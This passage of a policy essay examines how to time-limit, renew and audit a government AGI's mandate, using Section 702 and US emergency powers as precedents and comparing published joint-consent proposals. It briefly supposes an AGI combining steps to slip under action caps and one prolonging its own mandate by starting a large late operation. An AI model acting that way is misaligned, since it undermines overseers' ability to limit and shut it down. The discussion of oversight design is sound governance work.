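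Congress had always renewed the section in time. In the spring of 2026 it could not agree on whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages, so it passed two short extensions, of 10 days and then 45. By early June a three-year renewal with modest reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. The director is one of the two officials who write the certifications. Democrats who normally supported the program refused to renew it while Pulte had the job, and on June 12 the section lapsed.

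Collection continued because the law has a grandfather clause. Any order or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. Shortly before the lapse, the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) pointed out that the surveillance can go on until March 2027 because the court had approved the latest certifications on March 17. Companies that refuse to cooperate face fines of $250,000 a day or more, while those that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008, when it refused a directive after an earlier surveillance law lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply.

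Because the court approved procedures and not individual targets, this grandfather clause presumably lets the agencies keep adding new targets until the last day of the certification, so they keep most of the law's powers for nine months after it ended. If the court had approved individual targets, the government could only have finished its existing cases.

Six days before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked him to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

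In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new Democratic majorities take over in January. Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the program, expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Advocacy groups want Congress to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills and reconsider the reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill.

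If Congress does nothing, from March 2027 the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. They will no longer get approval for whole programs, but they will still be able to spy on foreign powers and their agents.

### Every layer should end together

An AGI's authority has several layers, and each can have its own end date.

| What can expire | In the power grid example | If it outlasts the others |
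|---|---|---|
| The law or mandate | The text the key-holders approved | The duty officer can issue new orders and request new credentials |
| Orders issued under it | An instruction to monitor one utility for a year | The AGI continues to follow old instructions, as the agencies do under Section 702 |
| The AGI's credentials | Passwords and digital keys for the utilities' systems | The AGI can still enter the networks, although nobody has authority to send it there |
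| Access to the model | The AGI's software and the computers that run it | Officials can give it the same work under another name |

The simplest rule is that nothing issued under a mandate can last longer than the mandate. If the mandate ends at time T and an order has its own end date t, the order stops at whichever comes first:

end of order = min(T, t)

The same rule can apply to credentials. Racioppi's design already has a similar rule for sub-agents, whose authority must end no later than their parent's. If orders could outlast the mandate, an official who expects to lose the renewal vote could issue a long order the day before. A one-year mandate that allows one-year orders could then last for almost two years.

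Access to the model is harder to end, because the same AGI may also be working under other mandates. The government could shut down the copies that worked under the expired mandate and erase their working memory. Otherwise, a copy that spent a year learning the layout of the utilities' networks could use that knowledge in its next assignment, possibly at an agency the key-holders never meant to have it.

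Some consequences of an AGI's actions will outlast any end date on its mandate. The AGI that ran the food inspection agency signed a ten-year contract for sensors, which would have stayed in force even if the mandate had expired after one year. The key-holders can require separate consent for any commitment that runs past the mandate's end. They can also decide in advance whether the government must delete the information the AGI has collected or lock it away for auditors.

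### How long should an approval last?

A year is a natural term for a human agency's approval, because its staff can only do so much in that time. An AGI can do far more. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours each. Running for a full year, the same agents would do almost 44,000 working years of labor.

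This treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, which could be wrong in either direction. Still, it gives a rough way to choose a term. Suppose a legislature is comfortable reviewing an agency of 1,000 people once a year. It is then accepting 1,000 working years of labor between reviews, and the equivalent term for an AGI is

hours between reviews = working years allowed × 2,000 ÷ number of agents

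| Agents working around the clock | Time to do 1,000 working years of labor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 1,000 | 12 weeks |
| 10,000 | 8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours |

Nobody can properly review a mandate every two hours. The key-holders would soon approve renewals as carelessly as programmers approve commands. It makes more sense to choose an interval that people can manage and limit how much work the AGI does between reviews. With a review every three months, a limit of 1,000 working years of labor per interval would allow about 900 agents.

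A mandate can also expire after a set number of actions or a set amount of computing power. The approval gate can easily count actions, but a limit of 10,000 gives the AGI a reason to combine many steps into one. Computing use is harder to disguise, although a more efficient model gets more done with the same amount. Neither limit measures harm, so the grid mandate would still need its cap on customers without power.

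The key-holders should also keep a calendar date on which the mandate ends. Without one, an AGI that works slowly could hold the same mandate for decades, through several governments and long after the original threat had gone. The mandate could end on that date or when the AGI reaches either of the other limits, whichever comes first. If it also ended a few weeks after each change of government, a new leader would have to seek approval instead of inheriting it.

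If an approval is limited by work rather than by date, an opponent can use it up. An intruder could set off thousands of false alarms, wait for the AGI to exhaust its computing allowance, and then attack. The key-holders could reduce this risk by requiring a warning when the AGI has used three-quarters of the allowance and by keeping a reserve for shutting down.

### Enforcing the end date

An AGI can keep running after its mandate expires, because officials may ignore the date or forget to switch it off. Giving it credentials that also expire can stop it without anyone giving an order.

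Suppose each substation's control computer accepts a command only if it comes with a digital credential that is valid for one hour. While the mandate lasts, a server issues a new credential every hour. After the mandate ends, the server issues no more, and once the last one expires, the control computers reject whatever the AGI sends. If the mandate ends at midnight and the server issues a full-length credential at 11:45, the AGI keeps its access for 45 minutes after the mandate has ended. The server should therefore shorten the last credentials so that they all expire at midnight. The AGI must also be unable to create accounts of its own, since it could use those to get in afterwards.

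Whoever controls the server could keep issuing credentials. A threshold signature would make this harder. This cryptographic method divides a secret key among several people and requires a set number of them to take part in producing a valid signature. Four of the five key-holders would have to sign each renewal, and the control computers would reject any credential without that signature. Two opponents holding keys could then stop the AGI by declining to sign, even if the leader's staff ran the server.

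Credentials only keep the AGI out of systems that check them, so it could go on planning or work through another system. A chip licence would go further, because the processors would not run the model without a valid signed licence. The licence could expire on a set date, which requires a clock that the operator cannot set back, or after a set amount of computation, which requires a counter that the operator cannot reset. Neither limit would work if the government had a copy of the model and other chips that did not check for a licence. The key-holders would therefore need to arrange the licensing before the government received the model. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic had no way to shut down a model after delivery.

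These methods also create a new risk that the AGI will stop in the middle of an attack if the server fails or two key-holders lose their parts of the key. An attacker might try to cause such a failure. Backup servers and spare key parts would help, but each one gives a thief something else to steal.

### Stopping in mid-operation

Suppose the grid AGI has disconnected two substations and is halfway through replacing their control software when its credentials lapse. It can no longer finish the job or undo it. Customers stay without power until engineers work out what the AGI had done and what it planned to do next.

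The AGI can prevent much of this by planning backward from the end date. Before it starts an operation, it should estimate how long the work will take, including time to reverse it if something goes wrong, and leave the job to the engineers if there is not enough time. It can divide a longer operation into stages that each leave the grid safe. If it has to stop between stages, the engineers can continue from there or follow its written instructions for undoing the work.

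A short wind-down period can deal with whatever remains. The key-holders would approve it along with the main mandate. It might last 48 hours and allow only a closed list of actions. The AGI could finish or reverse the current stage, reconnect customers, shut down its sub-agents and hand its records to the engineers. It could not start a new operation or collect new information. Agreeing to these terms in advance prevents two opponents from forcing a dangerous sudden stop, or two allies of the leader from prolonging the period. The grandfather clause in Section 702 is much looser, since it lets the agencies carry on largely as before.

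Sub-agents should stop before the agent that supervises them, and logging should continue until everything else has stopped. The AGI should also leave time to see the results of its last commands, since losing access may not cancel them.

An official who wants the mandate to continue could start a large operation in its final week and warn the key-holders that stopping it would black out a region. An AGI that puts too much weight on finishing its task might do the same unprompted. So the utilities' engineers should judge whether a late operation can stop safely, rather than the AGI or the official who ordered it.

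The engineers also need practice running the grid's defenses without the AGI. Once each term, the government could switch it off on an ordinary day to see whether they can. If they can't, the key-holders would probably never dare to use their right to end the mandate.

### The case against sunset clauses

The obvious objection to a sunset clause is that it creates an unnecessary risk. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse of Section 702 was not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have reduced to zero. Grassley warned of lawsuits and a temporary halt to collection, and said that in intelligence work "minutes do matter", according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). Collection continued because of the grandfather clause, so the episode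 is little evidence of how much harm a real stop would do. For the grid, the harm could be serious, especially if an intruder knew the end date and waited for it.

Deadlines also distort bargaining. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told States Newsroom that some supporters of Section 702 were using fear of a lapse to make members of Congress vote for a bill they might otherwise dislike. Leaving the vote until the last minute can prevent amendments, such as a warrant requirement. A key-holder who wanted a narrower mandate could likewise have to choose between accepting the old one unchanged and taking the blame for whatever happened after it expired.

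Opponents can use the deadline too. Republicans complained that Pulte's appointment had nothing to do with the surveillance law. This is not very convincing, because who controls a power affects how safe it is to grant, so a key-holder might sensibly withdraw consent when somebody new takes charge. Trading a renewal vote for a new highway would be harder to defend. Unfortunately, a rule against such trades would probably also stop key-holders from withholding consent over an appointment.

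Letting activity continue after an authorization lapses reduces the pressure on both sides. Because surveillance would continue after June 12, the Brennan Center could tell members of Congress that they did not have to accept a bill without reforms. But this also meant that the lapse restrained the agencies very little. Scheduling the renewal vote on an AGI mandate 60 days before its end date could provide some of the same benefit, because a failed vote would leave time for another proposal.

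When the broad mandate expires, it could also fall back to a narrower one that lets the AGI read the utilities' logs and advise their engineers but not control any equipment. Opponents could then let the broad mandate expire without leaving the grid undefended, so supporters would find it harder to frighten them into renewing it. Title I of FISA will be a similar fallback for American surveillance if Congress does not restore Section 702.

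Expiry lets a minority end something useful, and this is its hardest drawback to avoid. One country ended the Mali sanctions although thirteen voted to keep them, and under the four-of-five rule two key-holders could shut down an AGI that the other three rightly want to keep. The danger is greater when the key-holders are rival governments, because a dispute over something else could end the project. The Security Council's permanent members cast 47 vetoes from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Expiry is probably worth this risk for powers to spy on citizens or use force, because the key-holders can restore a mandate that ended too soon more easily than they can repair the damage from one that lasted too long. The argument is much weaker for an AGI that keeps hospitals supplied with electricity, unless people or a narrower system can take over when it stops.

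## Renewing an approval

An end date does little to restrain the people who use an AGI if they can extend the deadline themselves. US national emergencies, for example, end by law after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing them for another year. About fifty are in force, and the oldest dates from 1979.

### The National Emergencies Act

In *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counts more than 130 powers in American statutes that a president can use only in a national emergency, including powers to restrict travel, direct industrial production and close communications facilities. For a long time nobody kept track of them. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, Congress started looking in 1973, after President Nixon threatened to pay for military operations in Cambodia under a forgotten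 Civil War-era law. A Senate committee found more than 470 emergency powers, and in 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to control their use.

Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that, under the act, the president must name the powers the government will use, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues. Originally, majorities in both houses of Congress could also end an emergency without the president's signature, and Congress was supposed to consider doing so every six months.

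Congress lost the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. If the president vetoes its resolution, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed that resolution and a second one later. Congress has almost never held the votes on ending emergencies that are due every six months.

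The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. Sorting them by outcome gives roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| Still in force in late June 2026 | 51 |
| A president ended it | 32 |
| It lapsed because no president renewed it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 |

Congress has ended only one emergency, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023 with President Biden's signature. Twelve of the emergencies still in force are more than twenty years old. The total has grown quickly: the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 764, ARTICLE ONE Act* (2019) put it at 31 seven years earlier.

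The annual deadline has therefore ended very few emergencies, and a president can easily declare a lapsed one again. A 2020 emergency over the security of the electricity grid seems to have lapsed without a renewal notice. In August 2026 Trump declared a new one on the same subject, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026).

Even a missed deadline may have no effect. According to the Brennan Center, one of the emergencies over Iran lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the previous year's notice had come out early and nobody published the next one in time. A notice in March continued the emergency anyway. If an AGI's credentials had expired in January, it would have stopped working and somebody would have noticed. A mandate should also state that a late renewal counts as a new request, so that officials cannot revive an expired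 approval by issuing a late notice.

### Renewal without reasons

Presidents explain very little in their renewal notices. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency over the September 11 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In the 2024 notice, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, the reason given for keeping the powers is that "the terrorist threat continues". That may well be true, but it leaves out which powers the government still needs and how it used them during the year.

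A single notice can also renew several emergency declarations. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records a January 12 notice that renewed five, concerning the southern border, drug cartels, and tariffs on three countries.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump renewed the national energy emergency without adding any explanation. Federal agencies had used the emergency to keep coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind farms. Diamond, who works at an environmental law organization, concludes that the real aim was to promote fossil fuels. Whether or not that is right, a rule requiring evidence for renewal would have forced the government to explain why it was trying to block wind farms during a declared power shortage.

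Many of the renewals are probably sensible. Most emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or terrorists, and Congress might keep nearly all of them if it had to vote. The present law does not require a vote, so the president, who uses the powers, also decides whether they are still necessary.

### Requiring a vote

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end unless Congress voted to keep it. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) is the June version of a proposal by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) is by Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat.

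| | Current law | ARTICLE ONE Act | National Emergencies Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote by Congress | None | Within 30 days | Within 20 days on which Congress sits |
| Yearly renewal | The president publishes a notice | The president issues an order and Congress approves it | The president issues an order and Congress approves it |
| Longest possible emergency | No limit | No limit | Five years |
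| After Congress withholds approval | Does not apply | The same president may not declare it again | The same president may not declare it again |
| Account of the past year at renewal | Not part of the notice | A summary of what officials did | A summary of what officials did |

A simple majority of each house could approve an emergency. Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* adds that any member could force a vote and nobody could filibuster it. Under both bills, when an emergency ended, so would any contracts the government had signed under its emergency powers. That rule is much stricter than the grandfather clause that kept Section 702 surveillance running.

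In *H.R. 3988, ARTICLE ONE Act* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office expects that Congress would approve most declarations, though some might be shorter. In 2019 the office also thought there might be fewer declarations, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The office made these forecasts to estimate costs, and nobody has tested them. If they are right, the votes would matter mainly in contested cases. The border emergency of 2019, for example, would probably have ended after 30 days, because majorities of both houses opposed it.

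The bills also leave a large gap. They keep the old rules for emergencies that use only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and nearly all the emergencies in force rely on that act. Trump used it for the 2025 tariffs, so probably neither bill would have required a vote on them. The exemption may be partly meant to save Senate time. The ARTICLE ONE Act allows the Senate up to four hours to debate whether to take up an approval and ten more to consider it, so 51 separate renewals could take 714 hours a year, or almost 90 eight-hour days.

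None of this has become law. A Senate committee approved an earlier ARTICLE ONE Act 12–2 in 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*. A House committee unanimously approved another version in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Diamond wrote in April 2026 that Trump would almost certainly veto any such limit. In November the law professor Ilya Somin urged Congress to begin anyway. The proposals include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

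### Voting on a mandate

For an AGI, the official who uses the system should have to request renewal, and the key-holders should decide whether to grant it. The official knows what the AGI has done and should have to explain it. If the official also makes the decision, the renewals will probably resemble the emergency notices.

Renewal should normally take as many votes as the original approval. Suppose four of the five key-holders must approve the grid mandate but three can renew it. The leader then needs the fourth key-holder's vote only once, and could win it by promising restraint in the first year, a promise that would have no force afterward.

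The key-holders should also have to vote openly. The German parliament can extend an unchanged troop deployment by staying silent for seven days, which is reasonable when 300 sailors will go on doing what they did last year. But an AGI may have acted in ways nobody expected during the year, and if the key-holders can renew its approval by staying silent, nobody can tell whether they have read the record.

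If the key-holders can vote only on the whole mandate, two who object to one power must either accept it or shut down everything. Suppose they object to the AGI's power to isolate devices, because isolating a device can black out homes. If they voted on each power separately, they could remove that one and let the AGI go on reading logs, resetting passwords and installing patches. The ARTICLE ONE Act would give Congress a similar choice. Members could strike individual powers from the president's list, but could add only powers the president had asked for.

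However, voting on each term separately can produce a mandate that does not work. If the key-holders renewed the power to isolate devices but dropped the limit on how many customers can lose electricity, the AGI would be more dangerous than before. They could avoid this by only letting a renewal remove powers, and treating any looser limit as a new mandate. The utilities' engineers should also check that the remaining powers make sense together. For example, an AGI that may disconnect a substation needs a way to get it reconnected.

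### Sunset reviews of state agencies

American states have tried a more thorough kind of renewal, the sunset law. Under a typical sunset law, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. Colorado passed the first one for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years.

Most agencies survived their reviews, and those that legislatures abolished were often small licensing boards. By 1990 about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their review laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its system. Its review commission consists mostly of legislators, and the commission's staff usually examine an agency every twelve years before the legislature decides whether to continue it. Since 1977 the state has abolished or merged several dozen agencies, but more often an agency continues with changes to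 its powers or management.

This makes the Congressional Budget Office's forecast less discouraging than it sounds, because a review that approves nearly everything can still be useful if the threat of expiry makes the agency accept changes. This also suggests that reviewers need a staff and several months, since a legislature that receives only a notice cannot easily propose improvements.

State agencies may be a poor guide to how often key-holders would end an AGI mandate. A licensing board has employees and members of a profession who will defend it, and closing it rarely endangers anyone. An AGI that guards the grid might have fewer supporters in the legislature, but people would be much more afraid to switch it off.

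### What a renewal file should contain

The key-holders need an account of what the AGI did under the mandate. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a president seeking a renewal would have to describe the circumstances that require it, its likely duration, the planned actions and spending, and what officials had done in the previous year. This information is useful, but the president would write the report and would not have to list mistakes. A file for the grid mandate could have five parts.

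| Part of the file | What it should include | What the key-holders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by category | Devices isolated, passwords reset and patches installed, with the customers who lost power in each district | Whether the cuts kept falling on the same places, and which powers the AGI never used |
| Departures from scope | Every known act outside the mandate, and every doubtful case with the legal officer's answer | Whether officials have begun to read the mandate more broadly |
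| Refusals | Commands the approval gate blocked, requests the key-holders refused, and instructions the AGI refused | Whether somebody keeps testing the limits |
| Independent tests | All results, including failures, from testers whom the operators did not choose | How the AGI behaves in situations that did not arise during the year |
| Changes | New or retrained models, new tools, and changes to the AGI's memory or monitoring | Whether last year's record is still a guide to next year |

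The breakdown by district is meant to expose a duty officer who aims the power cuts at an opposition area, which might be visible over a year of cuts but would not be from any single one.

The legal officer's answers can gradually widen the mandate, so each answer should lapse at renewal unless the key-holders vote to adopt it. Under this rule, Congress would have had to vote on whether the 2001 military authorization covered "associated forces", and later the Islamic State.

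Refusals are harder to interpret. If the key-holders refused only two of 4,000 requests, the AGI may have behaved very well, or the key-holders may have stopped reading carefully. The file should therefore report how many planted test requests they caught. If the AGI refused more instructions than before, the people instructing it may be giving it improper instructions, or it may misunderstand its mandate. Auditors would have to read some of the exchanges to find out which.

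Somebody has to check the file against the original logs. The AGI could compile it, but people who answer to the key-holders should do the checking, and they can read only a sample. If they examine n randomly chosen acts and find no violation, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of violations is below p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If auditors sample 300 acts and find no violations, the share of all acts that broke the mandate is probably below about 1 percent. If the AGI took two million actions during the year, almost 20,000 of them could still have broken it. So sampling is reasonable for routine steps such as reading logs, but the auditors should examine every act that cut off customers. The calculation assumes that the log is complete and that an auditor who sees a violation will recognize it.

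The file has to be short enough for a minister or judge to read. Twenty pages, with access to the underlying records, would probably be more useful than 2,000. The auditors should write the summary so that operators cannot choose which failures it includes.

### When the model changes

A renewal file is evidence about the system that did the work. If the government replaces that system a month later, the key-holders have approved one AGI based on another's record. A retrained model may handle familiar cases as the old one did but behave differently in a rare case, such as an instruction from someone without the authority to give it.

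A better model can also make the same mandate more powerful. The key-holders may have let the AGI read the utilities' network logs because the old model could find little in them except intruders. A stronger model might work out from the same logs which employees were ill, looking for another job or meeting a journalist. That would still follow the mandate, but the key-holders agreed to a much smaller loss of privacy.

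The Pentagon's move from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok shows that a government may change models for reasons unrelated to the task. An approval for "an AI system" would have carried over to the new supplier. The draft grid mandate prevents this by requiring consent to any new model. It allows security fixes without new consent, but many small fixes can add up to a different system. Testers should therefore compare the current version with the one the key-holders approved, not only with last week's.

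The key-holders would not always have to review a new model from scratch. Before it took over, the new model could run alongside the old one without being able to send commands. It could also decide what to do in, say, 500 cases from the past year. If it disagreed with the old model in 40 of them, the auditors could examine those 40 and explain the differences to the key-holders. These comparisons would probably catch changes in everyday behavior. They would reveal less about abilities that the old cases did not require, so the new model would need separate tests of what it can do.

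An AGI can change a lot even if the underlying model stays the same. It learns a great deal about the utilities in a year, and a new tool may let it act on things it could previously only read about. The file should include both what the AGI has learned and any new tools, and the key-holders might reasonably decide that it should start the next term without most of its memory.

The main drawback is delay. Attackers will not wait for a vote before using a better model, and they may already know of weaknesses in the government's old one. A government could reduce the delay by testing the new model before the renewal vote and asking for approval of the model and the renewal together. If a replacement could not wait until then, the key-holders could vote on it separately. The old model should remain available in the meantime, so that they do not have to choose between an untested system and none.

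### Ritual and bargaining

Frequent renewal could easily become a formality. Presidents have renewed the national emergency declared after September 11 at 25 annual deadlines, and key-holders who approve the same mandate every three months may stop reading the file.

The emergency notices are weaker evidence for this objection than they appear, because no member of Congress has to read or approve them. The state reviews are a better comparison, and their problem was often the amount of work. Key-holders could hold a full review once a year and use the other quarterly votes to check a few figures, such as the number of power cuts, departures from scope and changes to the model. A bad figure would trigger another full review. The key-holders would also need to keep the number of mandates small, because forty mandates with four votes a year would mean 160 votes, and they would soon be approving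 them in batches.

Cohen's five-year limit would end every emergency it covers after five years and forbid a new declaration based on substantially the same circumstances. That is too strict for the grid, because hackers will still be attacking it after five years. But the key-holders could adapt the idea by requiring a newly written mandate every five years, so that somebody has to justify each power again. Officials might copy the old text, so it would help to have a team that didn't work on the first version draft the new one.

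Politicians can also hold up a renewal to get something unrelated. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill to extend five agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, because he wanted votes on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies from closing.

Key-holders could do the same with an AGI, but voting on each power separately would reduce what they can threaten. Two key-holders who wanted a favor could still block the power to isolate devices, but they would have to refuse every other power separately to shut the AGI down. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would make it harder for them to present a dispute over property taxes as a concern about grid security.

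## How far joint consent should reach below the goal

Even if the key-holders vote on each of the AGI's powers separately, someone else decides what the AGI does with the powers they approve. One way to judge an arrangement for joint consent is to list what a single leader could direct the AGI to do after the key-holders have agreed, without asking them again. Under the draft grid mandate, for example, the list includes choosing which customers lose power. The lists for four published proposals are very different because the proposals require consent to different things.

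### An international project with an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modeled on the organization that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project. The US would get 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone.

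Major decisions would need more support. These include which company develops the AGI, what values and limits the developers train into it, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the US could reach the threshold by persuading newer members with about 15 percent of the votes, even if every other founder objected.

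The draft is also unclear about how to count non-voting shares. Newer members can buy up to 23 percent of the project, but companies that buy shares cannot vote. If companies bought 22 of those 23 points and the count left them out, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two-thirds, and could make the major decisions alone too.

Even under the stricter rule, much depends on what "deploy" means. Suppose the members agree to deploy a model, and the US then wants it to plan a trade war against one of them. If each new use counts as a deployment, the US needs five other founders to agree. If deployment is a single decision to put the model into service, later uses are ordinary decisions, and the US can give the instruction alone. MacAskill wants the members to ensure that the AGI is not loyal to any one country, and such an AGI might refuse the instruction. But it might still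 follow a lawful instruction that has a majority behind it.

If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centers. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the US from seizing the project, and they might work well for that. But they give the other members little say over everyday use, because a decrypted model follows the instructions of whoever is using it, and a government would hesitate to shut down whole data centers over one bad plan.

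These terms would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The draft has no rule for what happens if they miss the deadline. If the temporary terms continued, the US would have little reason to give up its majority.

MacAskill defends the American majority on the grounds that the US probably would not join otherwise, and that the most likely alternative is a project the US dominates completely. That is a good reason to accept the 52 percent, but a weaker reason to leave the AGI's tasks off the list of major decisions, since no major decision could pass without American votes anyway. However, the US would presumably want the power to act as well as to block.

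### Orders to autonomous forces

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar come closer to requiring consent for single operations, but only for armed forces. They worry about a leader who commands enough robots and drones to seize power. One remedy is to let each officer control only a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Another is to let a large force act as one but require several people to approve its orders. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

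The sliding scale is a good idea. An order to move a supply depot might need three signatures, and an order to move the force from the border to the capital might need seven. But the leader could still direct any force below the size threshold without anyone else's consent. Ten groups of 500 drones can do much of what one group of 5,000 can, so the threshold has to apply to the combined size of all forces that take orders from the same person. The choice of approvers also matters, because officers whose careers depend on the leader may approve any order.

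Somebody also has to interpret what the approvers agreed to, such as whether "secure the capital" includes surrounding the parliament. Davidson and his colleagues consider training an AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but reject this because the writers could have intentions that nobody else knew about. Training it to defer to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. They see more promise in an AI that predicts what the committee would decide in good faith, but their firmest advice is to test an enormous number of ambiguous cases in advance.

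### Permissions and deployments

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project. The developers would have to convince the board that a model was safe before training it, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

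Access is easier to check than purpose. If the grid AGI asked to connect to a phone company's network, the board would see the request before anything happened. But once the AGI had access to the substations, the board would have no say over which district lost power, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role to technical safety as far as possible. The rest of the government would decide how to use the AGI strategically, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. She admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, and she leaves the risk of concentrated power outside her proposal. The board would mainly protect people from an unsafe AGI, and a president could still direct a safe one to do nearly anything its permissions allowed.

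O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban the use of advanced AI in certain government functions and require the executive branch to obtain a new law for each exception. The banned functions could include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, military deployments at home, and prosecutions. Each request for an exception would describe the system, its users, its safeguards, its permitted and forbidden uses, and the changes officials could make without returning to Congress. Congress might allow security fixes, for instance, but forbid officials to adapt the system to a riskier purpose. Officials who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them. This would give companies a reason to check what they are supplying.

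Under O'Keefe's scheme, a president could not turn a system approved for detecting fraud into one that monitors protesters. The president could still choose whom to investigate for fraud first, unless Congress had set a rule for that. Operations abroad would need no approval unless Congress put them on the list. O'Keefe would also exempt testing and development, but he warns that Congress must define both carefully. Otherwise officials could use a working system for years by calling it a prototype.

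To see the differences, suppose a leader orders an AGI already in service to look for tax fraud among the opposition's donors.

| Proposal | Would anyone else have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | No, unless the members count this as a new deployment |
| Forethought's rules for autonomous forces | No, although a separate rule in the same report would forbid partisan use |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Only if the AGI needs new access, such as to tax records |
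| O'Keefe's approval by Congress | Congress must have approved the system for criminal investigations, but it may not have restricted the choice of suspects |

### Formal and real authority

Whoever chooses the means can end up with most of the control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually accept the subordinate's proposal, because the boss cannot tell which alternatives are better and some of them would be disastrous. In their basic model, the boss learns enough to make an independent choice with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The subordinate then effectively decides with probability

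(1 − E) × e

An AGI would nearly always know enough to propose a plan. If the key-holders understand one plan in twenty well enough to compare it with the alternatives, whoever shapes the AGI's proposals effectively decides about 95 percent of the time, even though the key-holders sign every plan.

This may do little harm if everyone wants the same things. If the key-holders would have picked the same plan as the leader nine times out of ten, they end up with a plan they wouldn't have picked only 9.5 percent of the time. But a leader who wants to misuse the AGI will agree with them less often and will try harder to keep them from understanding the alternatives.

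When the key-holders consent only to a goal, they lack even formal authority over the means. Requiring their consent to plans gives them the right to refuse, but they need enough knowledge to use that right well.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Three are likely to affect key-holders: too many decisions, urgent decisions, and more than one boss. Joint consent always involves more than one boss, and each key-holder may leave the checking to the others.

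One remedy is better staff. O'Keefe wants Congress to have its own AI research office, where members could try out prototypes and some experts would work for the majority party and some for the minority. The key-holders of an AGI could also use a system from another developer to look for plans that the AGI left out. That would help most if the second system were nearly as capable as the AGI, but a government with a large lead in AI might have trouble finding one.

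In the model, subordinates under close control put less effort into finding good ideas because they expect the boss to overrule them. This probably matters little for an AGI, but it could matter for the officials who direct one, since they might stop proposing valuable operations that are hard to explain.

### Consent to plans

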